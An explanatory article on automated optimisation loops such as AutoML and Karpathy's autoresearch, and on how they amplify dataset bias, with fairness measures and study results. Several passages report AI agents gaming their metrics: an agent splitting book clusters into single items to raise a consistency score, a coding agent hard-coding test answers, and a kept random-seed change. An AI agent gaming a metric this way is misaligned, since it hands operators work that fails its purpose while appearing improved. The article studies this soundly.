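# How automated optimisation loops amplify dataset bias and game their metrics

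## What is an automated optimisation loop, and what can go wrong with it?

An automated optimisation loop repeatedly changes a model or program, scores each version and keeps the one that scores best. Engineers use these loops to set up machine learning models, which learn to make predictions from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. A loop can try a hundred versions overnight, but the version it returns may have an excellent score and still work badly for some groups of people, or not do the intended job at all.

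Every loop has four parts. The search space is the set of candidates the loop may consider. The proposal method picks the next candidate to try. The metric is the number the loop is meant to raise or lower, and the selection rule is usually to keep the candidate with the best value so far. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay might have a loop try decision trees between one and twenty levels deep, pick the depths at random, count the wrong predictions and keep the tree with the fewest. The bank's staff decide all of this before the loop starts. Once it is running, only the metric connects the search to what the bank wants.

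### From tuning to autoresearch

Loops differ mainly in how much they may change. The most restricted kind tunes only hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training begins, such as the learning rate (how strongly a model adjusts to each batch of examples) or the number of layers in a neural network. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) describes tuning as an "outer loop" around ordinary training. The outer loop tries different settings for the inner process, which fits the model to the data.

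The simplest tuners work through a grid of settings or pick them at random. Bayesian optimisation needs fewer trials. After each trial, it updates a statistical model that predicts the error of untried settings, then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement. If the best error so far is 10%, and an untried setting seems equally likely to give 8% or 14%, the expected improvement is half of two percentage points, or one point. The 14% result counts as zero improvement because the loop can keep the setting it already has.

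AutoML, short for automated machine learning, adds the choice of learning algorithm to the search. Thornton and colleagues wrote the combined problem as a single formula:

$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\ \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\ \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

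The formula selects the pair of algorithm $A^{(j)}$ and setting $\lambda$ with the lowest average loss, out of every algorithm in the collection and every setting it allows. The average is taken over $k$ different ways of dividing the data into a part for training and a part for checking. For each division, the algorithm trains on one part and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is measured on the other. In Auto-WEKA, the loss was the share of cases the model classified wrongly, and the collection held 39 classification algorithms. The formula does not take into account whose cases the model gets wrong.

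*Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) points out that a basic AutoML system needs only a dataset and a metric. Choosing the problem, collecting the data and judging whether the finished model meets its real-world purpose mostly happen outside the system.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a loop with far more freedom. It puts an AI agent (a language model that can write and run code) in charge of improving the training of a small language model. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the metric, and the agent must not change it. The second contains the instructions, which a person writes. The third contains the model and its training code, and the agent may change anything in it.

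In each experiment, the agent edits the training file, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit; if not, it restores the previous version and tries something else. This gives about twelve experiments an hour. The metric is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Better predictions need fewer bits, so lower is better. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used the same set-up. Its task instructions forbid changes to the data and the evaluation function, and count a crashed run as a failed experiment unless the agent can quickly fix an obvious bug.

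The loop produced real gains. One overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, according to VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI*. A two-day run of about 700 experiments found 20 improvements, which together cut a larger model's training time by 11% (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Most attempts fail. In an overnight run that a programmer described for O'Reilly, the agent kept nine of 40 experiments and discarded 28, and the other three crashed.

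Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML. He answered, in a Hacker News thread opened by the user simonpure, that an agent can rewrite code arbitrarily, so "the notion of a 'hyperparameter' dissolves". Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested how much this freedom helped. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's training file and gave each of nine methods 24 hours of computing time, with three repetitions. A classical tuner restricted to the 14 settings reached 0.9768 on average. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that could edit the code reached 0.9770, which is a tie given how much the runs varied.

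That result comes from a simple loop using the models of early 2026. *Large Discovery Models* (August 2026) found that Karpathy's plain loop levelled off at about 0.9767 after about 255 runs, while a more elaborate search over the same code, on the same schedule, got down to 0.9342.

Letting a loop edit code also widens the range of changes it can return as improvements. A commenter in the Hacker News thread noticed that the last "improvement" in Karpathy's published chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. The seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, so changing it reveals nothing about how to train a model. The noise between seeds can be larger than the gain from a change the loop keeps. *AutoScientists* (2026), which ran agent teams on the same task, put that noise at about 0.001 bits per byte, and its agents kept one change worth only 0.0004, though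 they confirmed it with a second seed. Running each version once and keeping whichever scores better cannot separate luck from progress.

Companies already use such loops on their own products. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes one at LinkedIn that searches for improvements to models within a fixed budget of experiments, with explicit checks and review by engineers. The thing being optimised does not have to be a machine learning model. Karpathy wrote that the method can work on "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", and VentureBeat describes a marketing version in which an agent rewrites a sales email, sends it and keeps the new wording if more people reply favourably.

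### Training, validation and held-out data

A model can score perfectly on examples it has memorised, so developers need to test it on others. They usually divide their data into three sets. The model learns from the training data, and the loop compares candidates on the validation data. The search does not use the held-out data, often called the test set. In the textbook procedure, developers use it once, at the end.

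The validation data needs a separate check because the search adapts to it too. No model has trained on those examples, but the loop has picked the one candidate out of hundreds that happened to do best on them. One user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. AutoScientists calls the block of web text behind the autoresearch score "held-out" because the model does not train on it. That term can mislead, because the loop scores every candidate on that block, which makes it validation data.

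This may matter less in practice than the textbook rule suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites earlier studies in which researchers reused the same public tests for years and most of the improvements still carried over to new data.

A more important limit for bias is that developers normally take held-out data from the same collection as the rest of their data. If that collection misrepresents people, the held-out data does too, and a model that has learned the distortion will pass the final check.

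### Dataset bias and how to measure it

A dataset is biased when it systematically misrepresents people or outcomes. One form of bias is under-representation, where the dataset contains too few cases from a group. Most skin image datasets consist largely of light skin, according to *CAMEO* (2026), and developers do not systematically test the resulting models on darker skin.

Biased labels are a different problem, which collecting more cases will not fix. A label is the answer attached to each training example. If a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions, and its managers turned down good female applicants, the data will label those women unsuitable. Weerts and colleagues list gender bias in software that reads résumés among the known cases of harm.

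Labels can also be wrong without anyone intending it, when annotators record a feature less reliably for one group than for another. Such errors may be hard to find afterwards. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) tested three signals meant to identify skin images where annotators might have omitted the label for erythema, a reddening of the skin. All three did worse than a baseline that used only the patient's disease, and one did no better than chance.

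The third form is a misleading correlation, where an irrelevant feature happens to accompany the right answer. Skin images often include a ruler or a dark rim from the camera, and models use these as clues. CAMEO cites an extreme case in which researchers erased the lesions from the training images and the classifier still beat a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance, even though it had not learned to recognise diseased skin.

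To find out whether a model treats groups differently, researchers measure group disparity. Write $R$ for the model's decision, $Y$ for the true outcome according to the labels, and $A$ for the group a person belongs to. Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of every group:

$$P(R=1 \mid A=a) = P(R=1)$$

Equalised odds requires equal error rates instead. Among people with the same true outcome, the chance of selection must not depend on the group:

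$$P(R=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(R=1 \mid Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Many models give each person a score, and the user then chooses a cut-off. Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve) for such models, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) defines the AUC gap as the AUC for the best-served group minus the AUC for the worst-served group.

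These measures can disagree about the same model. The table shows an invented hiring model with 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants, according to the labels | 60 | 30 | |
| Suitable applicants the model selects | 54 of 60 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 0 points |
| Unsuitable applicants the model selects | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 0 points |
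| Share of all applicants the model selects | 58% | 34% | 24 points |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly and misses demographic parity by 24 points. The AUC gap of 0.08 means it ranks Group 2 applicants less accurately overall, so its error rates would differ between the groups at some other cut-off.

The right measure depends on whether the labels are correct. If Group 2 really has half as many suitable applicants, even a perfect model would fail demographic parity. But if the labels reflect prejudice, a model can reproduce that prejudice while satisfying equalised odds. Weerts and colleagues therefore call equalised odds "bias-preserving" and demographic parity "bias-transforming", terms they take from Wachter and colleagues. Calculations on the dataset alone cannot determine which situation applies.

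### Two different worries

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) write that a measure stops tracking what it was designed to measure when someone optimises it as a target. Researchers have since distinguished four ways this happens. The law is relevant to almost every loop because almost every metric is a proxy, a number that stands in for a goal it does not fully capture.

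People who worry about optimisation loops usually have one of two things in mind, and it helps to keep them apart.

One is that the loop does exactly what its operators asked, with no cheating and a correctly computed metric, but the data is wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 70 Group 2 applicants labelled unsuitable were in fact suitable, and that prejudiced managers had turned them away. A better model would select those 20 as well. Its accuracy for Group 2, measured against the labels, would fall from 90% to 70%, and the loop would reject it. Under-representation also distorts the choice of model, because a smaller group counts for less in the overall score. If nine in ten cases come from one group, a model that is right 95% of the time for that group and 70% for the other scores 92.5% overall. A model that is right 93% and 85% of the time scores 92.2%, so the loop would choose the first model.

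The other worry is metric gaming, which many papers call reward hacking or specification gaming, where the loop raises the score in a way that defeats its purpose. Amazon's engineers ran into it during the twelve weeks of autoresearch on book recommendations described in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026). One of their two systems sorts books into a hierarchy of clusters, and its main score measured how consistent the clusters were. According to 科技行者's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026), a Chinese news report on the project, the agent raised the score by making a very large number of clusters. The hierarchy broke up into clusters of one book each, presumably because a single book is always consistent with itself, and the result was unusable. The engineers added limits and a separate measure of usability, but in more than 150 further attempts the agent never met the targets for consistency,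 purity and cluster size all at once.

Metric gaming and prejudiced labels call for different checks. Fresh data from the same source can expose some metric gaming, especially memorised answers. Askarbekuly and colleagues found that one coding agent had written the answers to individual test cases into its program. The behaviour disappeared when they added a held-out test, though they changed three other things at the same time. How often agents hard-code answers varies widely with the agent and the set-up. Fresh data from the same source will not expose prejudiced labels, because it contains the same prejudice, so someone has to compare the data with the real world to find them.

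Both problems arise because the loop selects candidates by their score alone. Let $M(c)$ be the score of a candidate $c$ and $G(c)$ be how well it serves the real purpose. The loop replaces $c$ with $c'$ when $M(c')$ is better than $M(c)$, regardless of $G$. This is usually harmless because $M$ and $G$ tend to improve together; Karpathy's 20 improvements, for example, carried over to a larger model. But when biased data or a loophole in the metric allows a change to improve $M$ and not $G$, the loop still accepts it. More computing time will not correct this, because every additional experiment applies the same test.

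A person watching the results could notice the problem and change the metric, as Amazon's engineers did, but these loops are attractive because nobody has to watch them. Karpathy advises researchers to take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective metric exists, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. There is some evidence that a loop can do part of this monitoring itself. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), an automated system improving a large language model detected that its proxy for the model's weakest subject had stopped being informative, and switched to a different target. So far, that finding comes from a single campaign.

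## How can a model end up more biased than its training data?

A single model can exaggerate the bias in its training data before an optimisation loop compares it with other finished models. Researchers call this bias amplification, meaning that the model's predictions link a group with an outcome more strongly than the training data does. It can happen because predicting the most common outcome is often the model's most accurate option.

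### Why guessing the majority pays

Suppose a model has to label the person cooking in a photograph as a man or a woman. In some photographs the model can't tell, and 66% of the cooks in those are women. If it answers "woman" for all of them, it will be right 66% of the time. If it answers "woman" for a random 66% of them and "man" for the rest, its answers will match the true proportions, but it will be right only 55% of the time (0.66 × 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.34). So the most accurate policy is to label 100% of these cooks as women, although only 66% are.

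A model amplifies bias less when some of the photographs are clear. Suppose 66 of 100 photographs of cooks show women, and half of the photographs are clear, including 33 of the women. The model labels the clear photographs correctly and labels all 50 ambiguous cooks as women, so it counts 83 women in total.

The exaggeration comes from forcing the model to give a single answer. Most classifiers first calculate a probability for each label and then output the most likely one. If the model output "66% likely to be a woman" for each ambiguous photograph instead, adding up the probabilities would give the right total. Keeping the probabilities is enough for someone who only needs totals, but a bank that must accept or refuse each borrower still has to turn them into decisions.

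In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to recognise what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it, using about 60,000 images covering 212 human activities. Women were the cooks in 66% of the training images of cooking, and in 84% of the images the trained model labelled as cooking. Ambiguous images may not explain the whole increase, because the model's design also let it learn directly which activities go with which gender.

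Cooking was one of the stronger cases. Across all activities, the share of the more common gender rose by an average of 5 percentage points, and only 45.75% of activities showed amplification. The average rise was 7.2 points for activities where one gender made up more than 70% of the training examples.

### How to measure it

For each activity, Zhao and colleagues found the gender that made up more than half of the people doing it and calculated how much that share grew in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that this can give the wrong answer when one group is more common overall. They re-examined predictions that Zhao's team had published for COCO, a photograph collection in which about 71% of the people are men. Men appear in 56% of the images with ovens, so Zhao's measure treats ovens as associated with men. But that is below their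 71% share overall, so ovens are actually associated with women. The model exaggerated this association by labelling fewer people near ovens as men, but the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

Zhao's measure also cannot show which prediction is at fault. The share of men in images with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model might be predicting keyboards because a man is present, or labelling people as men because a keyboard is present. Wang and Russakovsky checked each possibility separately. In images of men, the model predicted keyboards less often than they appeared. In images with keyboards, it labelled 78% of the people as men when the true figure was 70%. The problem was therefore in the model's gender predictions, and improving the object detector would not have fixed it.

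A third flaw is that the measure counts only the groups an outcome favours. If a model wrongly withholds the outcome from a group that already receives it less often, the score may not change.

Their replacement measures each direction separately. For a single yes-or-no outcome, the measure of how group membership affects the prediction is:

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A \to T} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s_a\,\big[P(R=1 \mid A=a) - P(Y=1 \mid A=a)\big]$$

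As before, $R$ is the model's decision, $Y$ is the label and $A$ is the group. $T$ is the task, meaning the outcome the model predicts. The bracket compares how often the model predicts the outcome for a group with how often the outcome occurs in that group. The sign $s_a$ is $+1$ if the outcome is more common in that group than in the data overall, and $-1$ otherwise. The model amplified the association if the total is positive and weakened it if the total is negative.

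Suppose 30 of the 40 women and 10 of the 40 men in a dataset are painting. A model predicts painting for 36 of the women and 6 of the men. The women's rate rises from 0.75 to 0.90, which amplifies the bias by 0.15. The men's rate falls from 0.25 to 0.15, which amplifies the bias by 0.10 because painting was already less common among men. The average amplification is 0.125.

Part of the original finding depended on the model's cut-off between "man" and "woman". Zhao's measure gave an amplification of 0.040 on COCO, where the model labelled 75.6% of people as men and the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off until the predicted and true totals matched on validation data, and the amplification fell to 0.001. Zhao's correction, which pushed the predictions towards the training proportions, had only reduced it to 0.021. A group's predicted rate differs from its true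 rate only when wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers don't cancel out, and moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other.

A model with a bias amplification score of zero can still be unfair. Like equalised odds, the measure treats the labels as correct. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, points out that removing amplification only returns the bias to its level in the training set. Wang and Russakovsky illustrate the problem using COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off, but at every realistic cut-off, the rate at which it wrongly classed people as high risk differed greatly between two racial groups.

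### Weak features and scarce data

Some amplification is needed for accuracy, but some is a mistake that better training could avoid. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) showed how to distinguish the two. Their measure, which is simpler and does not involve groups, is how much more often a model predicts a class than the class occurs.

They first analysed the most accurate classifier possible for two classes whose features follow bell curves. Let $p$ be the true share of the larger class and $D$ the distance between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations. The classifier then predicts the larger class for this share of cases:

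$$1-(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \beta=-\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $x$. If the larger class makes up 75% of cases and the classes are two standard deviations apart, the classifier predicts the larger class 79% of the time. If they are half a standard deviation apart, the features carry very little information about the class, and the classifier predicts the larger one 99% of the time. This generalises the cooking example. Removing the excess makes the classifier less accurate. If the classes are equally common, the excess is zero.

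Leino and colleagues then found amplification even when classes were equally common. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its error. When examples are scarce, it gives too much weight to features that are only slightly informative. One such feature does little harm, but hundreds that favour the same class can together push many predictions towards it. In simulations, the effect shrank as the amount of training data grew.

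This kind of amplification can almost disappear without reducing accuracy. Leino and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether annotators had called a celebrity's face "attractive", a label that applied to about half the images. The network's predictions were off balance by 7.7 percentage points. After the researchers removed its least influential features, the imbalance fell to 0.2 points, while accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%. The method barely helped on a colon cancer dataset, where the imbalance fell only from 23.1 to 22.6 points.

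### Model size, training time and how visible the group is

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created artificial groups to control the bias exactly. They sorted ordinary images into two classes and inverted some in each. The inverted images formed one group and the rest formed the other. In one setting, they inverted 20% of one class and 80% of the other. Inversion is unrelated to what an image shows, but it is easy to detect and, in this data, helps predict the class. They trained many networks at each setting and used the directional measure.

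The networks consistently amplified partial biases, but the amount depended heavily on whether the group was easier to recognise than the class. To test this, the researchers blended a picture that determined the class with one that determined the group. When the group picture was faint, the networks weakened the bias in the data. As it became more prominent than the class picture, they weakened the bias less and eventually amplified it.

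This may also explain why networks amplified the bias most in the early stages of training. They apparently learned to detect inversion before they learned to recognise objects. When the researchers swapped the roles, making inversion the class and the object the group, the networks weakened the bias early on instead.

Very small networks amplified the bias strongly, medium-sized ones less, and the largest ones more again. Hall and colleagues suspect that small networks can only learn the easy clue, while large ones learn both clues and use the group to make their predictions more confident. In the larger networks, amplification did rise with overconfidence, the tendency to give answers a higher probability than their accuracy justifies. In smaller networks, amplification fell as overconfidence rose.

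Amplification also depended on the amount of training data. It increased as the researchers reduced a large training set, which fits Leino's result, but decreased when the set became very small. A network that has only memorised a few examples may not have learned the bias well enough to exaggerate it.

Weight decay is a hyperparameter that limits how large a model's weights can grow. The best value for accuracy was 0.00019, but bias amplification was lowest at 0.00052. A loop that tunes for accuracy alone would therefore choose a value that amplifies bias more.

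Theory also predicts a best setting, but with a different definition of bias amplification. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares errors instead of predictions. It divides the gap in error between two groups when one model learns from both by the gap when each group has its own model. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification. If the shared model has errors of 10 and 16, and the separate models have errors of 10 and 13, the ratio is 6 divided by 3, or 2.

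They derived this ratio for ridge regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features and adds a penalty for large weights. They applied a random transformation to the data so they could vary the number of parameters, a rough stand-in for the size of a neural network. The formulas are exact only in the limit of very large datasets whose features follow a bell curve.

In the cases calculated, models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the gap, and smaller models narrowed it. When the two numbers were close, the shared model first narrowed the gap and then widened it as the penalty weakened. Weakening the penalty acts roughly like training for longer, so there may be a best penalty strength or a best time to stop training. The theory also predicts that amplification can occur when both groups are the same size and there is no misleading correlation,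 so balancing the dataset would not prevent it in those cases.

Subramonian and colleagues checked one prediction on images of red and green digits, where 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones had wrong labels. Separate networks for each colour had very different error rates, but a shared network did about equally well on both, as the theory predicted. This supports the claim that sharing a model can reduce bias, but it doesn't test whether the theory correctly predicts the best time to stop training.

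The two studies differ on early training. Hall's networks amplified bias most at the start, while Subramonian's ratio stays near 1 after a short training time. The studies measure different things, and Hall's result depended on groups that were easy to detect. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) offer theoretical support for a version of Hall's account. When one group is larger and the groups also differ in how much they vary, standard training tends to produce a "stereotypical" predictor that has learned only the majority's traits. Bachoc and colleagues prove a lower bound on the extra training needed to get past this stage.

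### What newer measurements confirm and what they change

Recent work confirms that models amplify bias when data is scarce. For *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, to mark eighth-grade science answers from California, using about 1,400 answers for each of five questions. Human markers gave English learners top marks less often than other students. The model widened that gap on all five questions, by 3.4% to 9.0%, or about 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. Adding 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners cut the amplification from 1.0 to 0.3 points on one question but made little difference on two others. Either 20 answers are too few or scarcity is only part of the cause.

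Newer evidence also supports the idea that models rely on stereotypes when the answer isn't visible. Wang and Russakovsky had found that covering up the people in photographs made their model rely more on the surrounding objects to predict gender. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) reports the same effect for both gender and race in BLIP, a model that writes image captions.

Making models larger does not reliably reduce bias. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) compared 194 models that link images and text in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. The correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 on a general image test, 0.48 on a test with one misleading feature and 0.05 on a test with several. Accuracy for the worst-served group was more consistently related to the size and quality of the training data. The study measured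 accuracy rather than amplification, so it does not directly test Hall's V-shape.

Measuring how much of a large model's bias comes from its data is harder. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used software to label the apparent gender of almost 200 million people in a huge collection of web images. They then counted how often men and women appeared with words such as "sailor". A straight-line fit to these counts explained 60–70% of the variation in gender bias between words in CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. The other 30–40% could be amplification, but it could also come from indirect associations in the data. The explained 60–70% could also include amplification, because a model that exactly doubled every bias would still fit a straight line perfectly.

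A model can learn the general lean of its training data rather than the pattern for each word. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation models whose training data leaned towards masculine forms. The models reflected that general lean instead of simply giving each term the gender it most often had in training, so checking the data for individual words would not have predicted their errors.

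Some studies compare the output of image generators with the workforce. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that Gen-4 exaggerated gender imbalances by about 43% relative to labour statistics, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced them. These figures cannot show whether the models amplified bias in their training data, which may have been more or less balanced than the workforce.

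When researchers control the training data, bias can change little between the data and the model's output. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained generators that produce images without a text prompt. For clear-cut features, the share of images with the feature differed between the output and the data by less than one percentage point on average. For features that vary by degree, the difference was 3 to 5 points, but much of that depended on the cutoff the labelling software used. The small changes fit the cooking example, because these generators draw from the range of images they have learned and do not have to pick the most likely one.

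The way a program draws words from a model's probabilities can bring amplification back. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write by filling in blanks over several steps. At each step, the default procedure for one such model, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank and keeps the words with the highest probability. If it draws "she" where "he" is more likely, it will probably discard "she" and draw again later. They estimated that this multiplies the odds of the more likely word by 2.3, enough to cut the other word's chance from 40% to 22%.

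The order in which a model writes is a separate source of bias towards men, because the text before the first pronoun tends to make a male character more likely. LLaDA gave a 66% probability to a manager being female, but only 21% of its stories about managers had a female one. When the researchers chose the character's gender first, using the model's own probabilities, the stories followed those probabilities closely, with no change to the model or its training data.

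Ordinary language models, which write from left to right, may be less prone to this. When Che and colleagues made Qwen2.5, a small open model, always choose the most likely next word, the share of female characters rose only from 78.6% to 81.7%. This rise is much smaller than the jump to 100% in the cooking example, but it is an average over many occupations, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

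## Does searching over many models make the bias worse?

Searching can make bias worse. A loop that compares models by their average score will accept a large loss for a small group if a small gain for a large group outweighs it in the average. Experiments show that models with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in their results for each group. It is less clear how often searching makes bias worse, because very few studies have measured group disparity before and after a search that optimised only accuracy.

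### How an average weights the groups

Overall accuracy is an average of each group's accuracy, weighted by the size of the group:

$$\text{Acc} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of people from group $g$ in the validation data and $n$ is the total. Suppose the data has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B. One percentage point of accuracy is nine people in group A but one person in group B. If a change raises accuracy by 1 point in A and lowers it by 6 points in B, the model gets nine more people right in A and six fewer in B. Overall accuracy rises by 0.3 points, so the loop keeps the change. The table shows what happens if the loop finds five such changes in a row.

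| Changes kept | Group A | Group B | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 75% | 79.5% | 5 points |
| 1 | 81% | 69% | 79.8% | 12 points |
| 2 | 82% | 63% | 80.1% | 19 points |
| 3 | 83% | 57% | 80.4% | 26 points |
| 4 | 84% | 51% | 80.7% | 33 points |
| 5 | 85% | 45% | 81.0% | 40 points |

The score improves at every step, yet the final model does worse than a coin toss for group B on a yes-or-no question. The loop would keep a change that lost almost 9 points for B if it gained one point for A. This can happen even if every label is correct and the loop has no data on who belongs to which group.

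The example assumes that every change helps one group at the expense of the other, but in practice many changes help both. A better learning rate might raise each group's score by a point, which would raise the overall score by a point instead of 0.3. The arithmetic shows that a loop can improve the overall score at a small group's expense, but we would need measurements to know whether this usually happens.

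A wider gap also doesn't always mean that the worse-off group has lost much. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, discuss three hypothetical skin cancer models from an earlier survey. The first is right for 89% of women and 99% of men, the second for 90% and 92%, and the third for 86% of both. A loop would choose the first, which has the highest average and the widest gap. For women, it is only one point less accurate than the second model and three points more accurate than the third. Most people in the survey called the first model the fairest. Forde and colleagues reply that the answer might change for breast cancer, which is much more common in women, if that one point meant more missed cancers.

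### Similar scores, different gaps

The gap between groups can change even when the score barely changes. Forde and colleagues trained the same chest X-ray model 50 times with identical hyperparameters, varying only the random seed, which affected only the order of the training images. For any one medical finding, the AUC of the best and worst models differed by at most 0.023.

The researchers then compared how often the models detected each finding in patients who had it. The detection rates for men and women differed by up to 29 percentage points. For one finding, the gap varied by 23 points from model to model. This is a case of model multiplicity, where many models score about equally well but treat people differently. Karpathy's agent kept a new random seed as an improvement. In a medical model, the same kind of edit could widen a gap like this without changing the score much.

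The experiment did not include a search, so it shows how much the gap can vary but not which gap a loop would end up with. Some of the variation may also be specific to the patients tested. The researchers included any finding with more than 50 test cases for each sex, and with 50 cases, one more missed diagnosis lowers the detection rate by two percentage points.

Hyperparameters can have a similar effect. In *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries*, Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested five common learning algorithms on six tasks, such as predicting from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They searched for the fairest and the most biased settings whose accuracy was no more than one percentage point below the default's. One of their measures was the equal opportunity gap, which in the census task is the difference between the share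 of high-earning men and the share of high-earning women whom the model correctly identifies. Among settings within one point of the best accuracy, the gap ranged from less than 1 point to 23 points.

The size of the range depended heavily on the algorithm and the task, as these four cases show.

| Algorithm and task | Accuracy of all accepted settings | Gap, all accepted settings | Gap, within one point of best accuracy |
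|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, income, by sex | 79.6–81.1% | 0.1–23.0 points | 0.1–23.0 points |
| Random forest, income, by sex | 83.0–85.7% | 4.8–32.3 points | 7.5–23.0 points |
| Decision tree, income, by sex | 79.2–84.9% | 0.2–50.2 points | 5.5–18.1 points |
| Discriminant analysis, reoffending, by race | 96.1–97.1% | 0.0–0.5 points | 0.0–0.5 points |

For decision trees, keeping only the most accurate settings removed the most biased models but also the fairest. This can happen because a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between groups but is rarely accurate. For logistic regression, the same filter did not narrow the range of bias.

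An ordinary loop would not deliberately search for the extremes, so these figures do not show where in the range it would end up. The ranges may also be too wide, because the researchers measured the gap on the same validation data they used for the search, and some extreme results may be luck. This problem matters more for their German credit dataset, which left only 250 people for validation, than for the census data, which left about 12,000.

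Some settings affected bias consistently. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, each of which sorts people into groups called leaves and predicts the most common outcome in each leaf. If every leaf must contain many people, a minority with its own pattern is likely to share a leaf with the majority and get the majority's prediction. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found that the minimum leaf size helped separate high-bias forests from low-bias ones on all four of their datasets. So did a setting that lets each tree consider only a random selection of the features. For support vector machines, another common algorithm, the effect of the settings depended mostly on the task.

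Keeping a model simple does not always harm minorities, however. Weerts and colleagues say that regularisation, which penalises complexity, can produce a model that fits only the majority, but they also cite experiments from 2021 in which stronger regularisation often gave fairer results. Similarly, in Hall and colleagues' image networks, the weight decay that minimised bias amplification was stronger than the level that maximised accuracy.

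### Cleaning the data automatically

Some loops also choose how to repair errors in the data before training. These repairs could help or harm disadvantaged groups, whose records often have more gaps. Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, using five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They filled in missing values, replaced outliers (unusually high or low numbers) with typical values, and reversed labels that a program had flagged as probably wrong. They then compared models trained on the cleaned data with models trained on the original, 26,400 in all.

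The study used two measures of fairness. Equal opportunity, which matters most to applicants, means the model selects the same share of deserving people in each group. Predictive parity, which matters most to a lender, means the people it selects are equally likely to be deserving in each group. Across both measures, for groups defined by sex, race or age, cleaning made fairness worse in 212 of 636 comparisons and better in 108, with no significant change in the other 316.

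A loop would normally keep a cleaning method only if it improved accuracy, so the table counts only the cases in the published results where accuracy improved. Each case is one combination of dataset, group, model and cleaning method.

| Problem repaired | Cases where accuracy rose | Equal opportunity: worse / no clear change / better | Predictive parity: worse / no clear change / better |
|---|---|---|---|
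| Missing values | 47 | 21 / 14 / 12 | 18 / 8 / 21 |
| Outliers | 42 | 28 / 14 / 0 | 3 / 27 / 12 |
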